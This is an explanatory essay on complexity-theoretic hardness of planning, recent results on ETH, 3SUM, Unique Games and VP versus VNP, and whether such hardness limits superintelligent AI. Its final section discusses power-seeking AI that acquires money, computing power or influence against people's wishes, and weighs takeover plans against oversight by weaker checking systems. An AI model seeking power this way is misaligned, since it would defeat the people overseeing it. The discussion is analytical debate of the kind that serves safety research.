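The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis says that satisfiability takes close to 2ⁿ steps if clauses can be long enough. One version considers each fixed clause length separately. The new algorithms disproved it along with ETH, because they work for every fixed length. Another version allows clauses of any length within the same formula. Brunner and colleagues report that this version remains open, so a bound of nearly 2ᵛ steps for planning would now have to depend on it.

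The last bound in the table needs no assumption because it only relates two problems. A much faster planner of the kind it describes would yield a faster algorithm for graph coloring, the problem of coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same color. This holds however hard either problem turns out to be.

None of this makes planning faster. Bäckström and Jonsson translate 3-SAT into planning, but using the new algorithms for planning would require a compact translation in the opposite direction. The usual one has a variable for each fact at each step of the plan, so a problem with 100 facts and a 100-step plan becomes a formula with at least 10,000 variables, although the problem itself has only 2¹⁰⁰ states. The new algorithms' speedup is far too small to make up for this. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar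 obstacle for problems that ask for a connected set of points in a network. The natural translation takes about n log n variables, and even that is enough to cancel the gain.

Another group of planning results measures difficulty by the length of the plan, k. With 100 actions to choose from, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, sequences of ten actions. A better algorithm might confine the exponential growth to a factor that depends only on k, so that the running time would grow as the same power of the problem's size for every k. In 2015, Bäckström, Jonsson and two colleagues proved that finding shortest plans is W[2]-complete when measured this way, so no such algorithm exists unless the classes FPT and W[2] are equal. ETH would have implied that they differ, but its failure does not show that they are equal. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* rebuilds other bounds on a closely related assumption,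 so this kind of argument can continue without ETH.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

Two hypotheses about much easier problems failed three weeks before ETH did. In the first problem, 3SUM, a program must determine whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, which takes about n² steps by the textbook method. The second is all-pairs shortest paths in a network, which the Floyd–Warshall algorithm solves in about n³ steps. After decades of attempts produced only tiny improvements, theorists hypothesized that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

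Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). Their algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. Claude found the underlying algorithm, which the two researchers then simplified and extended. It speeds up an old method of multiplying matrices by skipping calculations that contribute only to unneeded entries.

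In practice, the savings are negligible. On a billion numbers, reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 percent of the running time, ignoring any other overhead. Halving the time would require an input of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for 3SUM and a network of about 10⁶⁰² points for shortest paths.

Both problems are in P, so these results don't affect whether planning is intractable. They show that decades without a better algorithm are weak evidence for an exact exponent. Sikka and Sikka's assumption that shortest paths need n³ steps is now known to be false by a fixed power of n, though the difference has no practical effect. P ≠ NP is harder to refute in this way because that would require reducing an exponential running time to a polynomial one, not just improving an exponent by 0.0008, which was enough to disprove the 3SUM hypothesis.

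Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that a translation between problems is useful whether the problems turn out to be hard or easy. Researchers had translated 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem about triangles in networks to show that the triangle problem was hard. Once Claude had a faster algorithm for a version of the triangle problem, the same translations gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. The translations used to show that planning is hard would likewise turn a fast planner into a fast method for 3-SAT.

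### Unique Games and approximate plans

Other results from the same autumn strengthened the case for hardness. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values. Each rule links two variables, and the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard if even a small share of the rules must fail. Under his conjecture, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which 99 percent of the rules can hold from puzzles in which at most 1 percent can.

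On October 6, OpenAI proved the conjecture in a release of 722 manuscripts, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *New Math from OpenAI*. Over two decades, theorists had shown that if the conjecture holds, many simple approximation methods are the best possible. Those results now depend only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

One of them concerns the hard part of finding a shortest plan in Blocksworld, which is finding the smallest number of extra stops on the table. Gupta and Nau showed that this can encode the problem of deleting as few links as possible to remove every loop from a network. A 2008 result by Venkatesan Guruswami, Rajsekar Manokaran and Prasad Raghavendra implies that, if the conjecture holds, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where deleting 1 percent of the links is enough from networks where nearly half must be deleted. The same is true for any percentage above zero, however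 small. So if the conjecture holds and P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the number of extra stops to within any fixed factor.

A program can still quickly find a Blocksworld plan at most twice as long as the shortest. Under the new result, the number of extra stops is harder to estimate than the plan's total length.

### VP and VNP

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant formulated in 1979. It concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to evaluate a formula, rather than the number of steps a computer takes.

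The Czech technology site Root.cz explains the difference with two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both use the same products, but the permanent adds them all and the determinant subtracts half of them. With 30 rows, there are about 2.7 × 10³² products. The minus signs allow many of them to cancel, and a standard method finds the determinant with about 9,000 multiplications. The best known methods for the permanent take tens of billions of operations. If VP ≠ VNP, no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of operations.

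This result is unconditional, but it doesn't imply P ≠ NP, because the theorem doesn't cover programs that also compare numbers, look at individual digits or take different steps depending on what they find. According to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thinks the proofs could bring researchers closer to settling P versus NP, but that new approaches will probably be needed.

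OpenAI also proved an exact limit for a problem in P. Root.cz reports that the best possible exponent for multiplying square matrices is 2.25, in a model that counts arithmetic operations. Such a proof gives an algorithm with the best exponent and shows that no other algorithm can have a lower one, whereas the lower bound in the 3SUM hypothesis was only assumed.

### P versus NP in December 2026

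As of early December 2026, nobody had published a proof that P equals NP or that it doesn't. Basu and Sabin (2026) wrote on November 28 that the question was still open and that most computer scientists expect the classes to differ (*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). On November 20, after Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson called P versus NP the "Final Boss" among open mathematical problems. Five days later, after the proofs about VP and VNP, he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

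A proof that P ≠ NP would establish unconditionally that it is hard to find shortest plans in Blocksworld, or any plan at all in Sokoban or in planning generally. It would not restore the bounds that depended on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), because an algorithm that takes n to the power of log n steps could still exist. For 1,000 facts, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹ for searching every state.

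If P equaled NP, polynomial-time algorithms would exist for finding shortest plans in Blocksworld, Logistics and the other NP-hard domains with short plans. Basu and Sabin note that a proof that P equals NP would not necessarily provide a method fast enough to use. General planning could still be intractable, since P might differ from PSPACE. Planning with variables would certainly still be intractable, and the Tower of Hanoi would still take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

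## Does the hardness of planning limit a far more capable system?

P very probably differs from NP, and if it does, no future system, however intelligent, can find shortest plans for all Blocksworld problems in polynomial time. That limit alone does not show that a superintelligence, meaning a system that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, would gain little from its extra intelligence. Some writers draw this conclusion, but it requires several further steps, most of which are doubtful.

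### The case for a limit

Raye writes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, "If P≠NP, that holds for every possible reasoner." Scheduling, optimal planning and simulation have solution spaces that grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and a superintelligence would have to search them. It might have better heuristics than people, but it could not change the problems' complexity class. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the venture capital firm Pebblebed, uses the same point against people who fear a godlike AI.

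The AI researcher Toby Walsh gives a more careful version in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He grants that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that AI often solves hard problems in practice with heuristics. But he argues that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman system will be unable to solve some classes of problem well, even approximately. Helmert's results support him. In Rovers, for example, no polynomial-time planner can guarantee a plan within a fixed multiple of the shortest length unless P equals NP. Walsh still expects machines to surpass human intelligence, and doubts only that their intelligence will then grow exponentially.

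The writer Ramez Naam applies the argument to the design of AI itself. Suppose the effort needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI, so there would be no runaway improvement. One objection is that the AI could produce a mind as intelligent as itself by copying itself.

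In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad bases his case for diminishing returns on the history of research. He reports that US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving at the same pace because companies put vastly more money and people into the work. Good ideas seem to get harder to find, but progress can stay fast for decades if the effort grows quickly enough.

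Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, sets out the whole argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* in order to rebut it. In shortened form, it has five premises:

1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
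5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five are true, even the most intelligent AI will have little effect on the world. Gwern considers each one questionable or false.

### Typical problems and approximate answers

The first two premises depend on the worst case being typical and on only a perfect answer being good enough. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet researchers have found provably shortest tours of up to 85,900 places. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest length. Closing that gap could take an enormous amount of computation and would gain a delivery company almost nothing.

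Planning has similar cases. The Airport domain is PSPACE-complete, but Gwern cites a planner by Jussi Rintanen that solved a competition problem from it with 13,840 possible actions. The planner turned the problem into a logical formula with about 1.5 million variables and 140 million clauses. It found a plan with 85 time steps and proved that no plan with 65 exists.

These successes don't show that hard instances are rare everywhere. Road maps and airports have much structure that a solver can use, whereas random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold have very little. A complexity class is still a useful warning about problems nobody has tried to solve. How much it limits an AI depends on which instances the AI meets and how good the answers must be.

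Mathematics allows a sharper test of the argument because a stronger theorem applies there. No program can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from the usual axioms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, the philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) conclude that settling open questions will remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason that it is difficult for people. They examined three formerly open questions that automated methods had settled, and found that each success came from a form of brute-force search. Each question also concerned a logically simple statement, of a kind that a computer can confirm by finding one suitable finite object.

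Dean and Naibo's examples of open questions included the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's models have since proved. Unlike statements of the simple kind, the hypothesis makes a claim about infinitely many cases, so nobody could prove it by checking cases one at a time. The theorem behind their argument is still true, but it concerns all statements at once and never implied that any particular famous problem was out of reach.

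### How far a planner can look ahead

The third premise, that the best agent will be only slightly ahead, is roughly right if the agents differ only in computing power. Suppose a planner has ten options at every step and can examine 10⁹ states. There are 10ᵈ sequences of d steps, so it can look 9 steps ahead. With a thousand times as much computing power, it can examine 10¹² states and look 12 steps ahead, only three more than before.

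Now suppose that the planner keeps its original budget but learns a heuristic that halves the number of options worth considering. It can then look ahead about 12.9 steps, the solution to 5ᵈ = 10⁹. Looking that far ahead without the heuristic would take about 7,500 times as much computing power. The table extends the calculation to better heuristics.

| Options worth considering at each step | Steps ahead with 10⁹ states | Steps ahead with 10¹² states |
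|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 12.9 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 18.9 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 29.9 | 39.9 |

A heuristic takes time to apply. If it makes each state take 100 times as long to examine, the planner can examine only 10⁷ states, but it can still look 10 steps ahead instead of 9. With the same total time, halving the options is worthwhile unless it multiplies the time per state by more than 2⁹, or 512.

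Even with the heuristic, the search still grows exponentially. With five options per step, looking ten steps further takes about ten million times as much computation. The heuristic may also discard the one move that works, and if P differs from NP, no fast heuristic can be right about every instance of an NP-hard problem. But on the problems a planner meets, good judgment can matter far more than hardware. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the simple rule leaves only one option per move.

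Planners can also look further ahead by taking bigger steps. If each step is a subtask that the planner can already carry out in 10 actions, a search 9 steps deep covers 90 actions. People plan a journey this way when they decide which train to take before thinking about how to get to the station.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) draw a similar lesson from the history of AI. They write that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess. They attribute the breakthroughs to more efficient search, which uses heuristics to rule out most possibilities and learned estimates to judge how good a position is.

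*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) seems to disagree, attributing half or more of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. But this share implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use faster computers. Computing power also grew exponentially, which is enough for steady gains in search depth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If all of that growth went into a brute-force search with ten options at each step, it would reach one step further each year.

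Better hardware can also improve judgment, because training a heuristic takes a lot of computation. A developer with a thousand times as much computing power can use it to search three steps further ahead, or to train the heuristic, where the gain is harder to predict and may be much larger.

### Small advantages that accumulate

Even a small lead can have large effects, contrary to the fourth and fifth premises. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player in history, with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016. Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882 and Komodo's was 3358. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of

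1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

points per game. If no game were drawn, it would win 94 percent of single games and 99.8 percent of five-game matches. A game consists of many moves, so the program's advantage on each move can be much smaller than that.

Neither people nor programs can play chess or Go perfectly. Go, generalized to boards of any size, is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. That hardness applies to people and programs alike, yet programs have become far better at Go than any person. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson making the same point about conflict in general. He writes that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems in polynomial time, because they would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than ours.

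Advantages compound outside games too. An investor who earns 8 percent a year instead of 7 has about 59 percent more money after 50 years. A shipping company whose profit is a few percent of its revenue greatly increases that profit by cutting its costs by one or two percent.

But chess unusually favors the stronger planner. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can simulate any line of play exactly. The weaker side also can't call for help or refuse to continue. Where luck has more influence or other people can intervene, a small advantage in each decision may add up more slowly or not at all.

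### Ciphers and chaotic systems

Some tasks do stay hard in practice. A 128-bit encryption key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A computer a thousand times as fast would still need 11 billion years, and adding ten bits to the key would cancel the speedup.

This calculation assumes that the attacker has no shortcut. P ≠ NP doesn't guarantee this, because most instances of a hard problem could still be easy, while a cipher must be hard to break for almost every key. A more capable system may find a weakness that a cipher's designers missed. The one-time pad is an exception, because it combines the message with a random key of the same length that the sender never uses again. To someone without the key, every message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so no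 amount of intelligence or computing power helps.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory says nothing practical about the limits of AI. This goes too far if sound ciphers exist. A commenter on the post expects that even a superintelligence will be unable to break some of them, but doubts that this would limit its power much. An attacker rarely has to break the cipher. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has gotten around encryption, such as intercepting computers in the mail to plant bugs, stealing keys, and exploiting software errors before anyone else knew about them. Pebblebed's essay proposes building the barriers around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do, but such barriers protect only against attacks that have to go through them.

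Chaotic systems such as the weather set a different kind of limit, because small differences in them grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for two more days, and measuring a thousand times as precisely adds about 20 days. As Raye notes, the range of the forecast grows only with the logarithm of the precision, and quantum physics limits how precise a measurement can be.

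*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that this limit remains at any scale and in any design, and that an agent cannot, in general, even determine how far ahead it can predict. These limits would remain even if P equaled NP, because a forecaster would still lack the measurements it needs.

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the theoretical computer scientists Barak and Edelman, applies this idea to strategy. They expect AI to surpass people in engineering, hacking and parts of science, where someone can judge each piece of work on its own merits. They are skeptical about plans that run for years and depend on the reactions of many people. Such situations are chaotic, so beyond a certain point a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive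 and AI engineers.

Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors about 1.2 above. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1 percent. But in the same data, chief executives' average score rises with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. The scores also cover only the range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it.

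A planner may not need long forecasts. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A driver in gusty wind cannot predict the next hour's gusts, but can stay in lane by correcting the steering after each one. An AI that acts, observes the result and adjusts can pursue a distant goal in the same way. Working this way takes time and leaves traces, which may give people a chance to notice and respond.

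Experiments also take time. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that reasoning has diminishing returns in the real world because AI has already absorbed most human knowledge, and getting new data takes physical effort as well as computation. This is a good reason to doubt that a system could work out everything from a data center, but it doesn't show how many experiments the system would need. Better reasoning can reduce that number, and researchers in drug development and materials science already use machine learning to do so.

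### Claims that human-level AI is impossible

Other authors use complexity theory to argue that nobody can build a human-level system in the first place, at least not by machine learning. In the peer-reviewed paper *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "decoys" at best.

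In a task called AI-by-Learning, a learner receives examples of situations, each paired with something a person might do there. The learner must then find a program, within a given length limit, that chooses a suitable behavior noticeably more often than random guessing would.

To prove that the task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues show that an efficient learner could also solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the examples are strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does much better than a coin toss, and the problem is to determine which. One could run the learner on some of the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did noticeably better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist. Since earlier work had shown that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable,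 they conclude that no efficient learner exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. The labeled strings can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, but the examples of human behavior come from one highly structured source. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A learner might therefore do well on human behavior and fail on arbitrary strings. The proof rules out only an efficient learner that works for every source, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple functions cannot be learned efficiently.

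Guerzhoy shows that the proof must be wrong by replacing "human behavior" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs used to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that no machine can learn to classify these photographs, which neural networks had been doing since 2012. It would even imply that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

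It is a mistake to apply a theorem about planning problems in general to a five-block puzzle. Guerzhoy compares this to calling a particular satisfiability problem intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete, when it might be an easy 2-SAT problem.

Repairing the proof would require describing human behavior in precise mathematical terms and showing that it is hard to learn. The proof would also have to account for how some learning methods suit some kinds of data, as convolutional networks suit images. One approach might use the fact that people can carry out algorithms, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography, whose results are very hard to learn from examples. But people usually do this with pen and paper, and Guerzhoy notes that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is possible.

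Even if the proof were repaired, a system might still plan better than people without behaving like them. Chess programs, for example, surpassed the best players without learning to imitate their moves.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that human-level AI is impossible for a different reason. In their view, human minds and their surroundings are complex systems that nobody can model adequately with mathematics, and a computer can only run models. Such systems are non-ergodic, meaning the average over one history can differ from the average over many possible histories. Machine learning assumes that future data will resemble the training data, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that it cannot cope with truly new situations. They say their argument is not about computational speed or hardware.

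Landgrebe and Smith's argument would be unaffected if planning were in P, so hardness results don't support it. Its weak point is the inference that a system without guarantees will certainly fail. A learning system can do well in new circumstances even if no theorem guarantees it. They also say that people respond appropriately to such situations without any preparation. If people can do this without a complete mathematical model of the world, it isn't clear why a machine would need one.

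### Power-seeking AI

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI concern power-seeking, in which a system acquires money, computing power or influence because these would help it achieve almost any goal. People worry that a system might do this against their wishes and that nobody could stop it. Complexity theory is relevant to both sides of this debate.

The hardness of planning counts against any scenario in which the AI plans perfectly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) criticizes the tacit assumption that self-improvement would continue up to the limits of intelligence itself, and criticizes using omniscience or perfect rationality to model what happens next. Improvement may stop much earlier because of the hardware, the type of algorithm or the limitations of the system that started the process. Even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.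 A takeover plan is therefore implausible at any level of intelligence if it requires the AI to break a sound cipher by brute force or predict years in advance how millions of people will behave.

The hardness of planning wouldn't necessarily make a power-seeking system weak, because its opponents face the same limits. To outmaneuver a company or a government, it needs better plans than theirs, but its plans can still be very far from optimal. Genewein and colleagues list complexity theory among the fundamental limits on superintelligence, but note that its bounds often concern the worst case and that approximate solutions often work well. They add that such limits don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do something specific, such as cure aging.

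Barak and Edelman point out that people opposing the AI would have their own AI tools, including systems built for short, checkable tasks. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a weaker system may be able to check a stronger one's proofs or the security of its software. Such tools could considerably reduce the stronger AI's advantage if people build them in time and use them. Checking works less well when nobody can state exactly what to check, as with a business strategy whose effects take ten years to appear.

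Hardness thus prevents any planner from planning perfectly, but it does not determine how much better one planner can be than another. In the search example, two planners had the same computer and faced the same exponential problem, yet one could look 9 steps ahead and the other 30, because the second had learned to ignore eight of the ten options at each step. The theory of P and NP does not establish how good such judgment can become on the problems that matter in a struggle for power.
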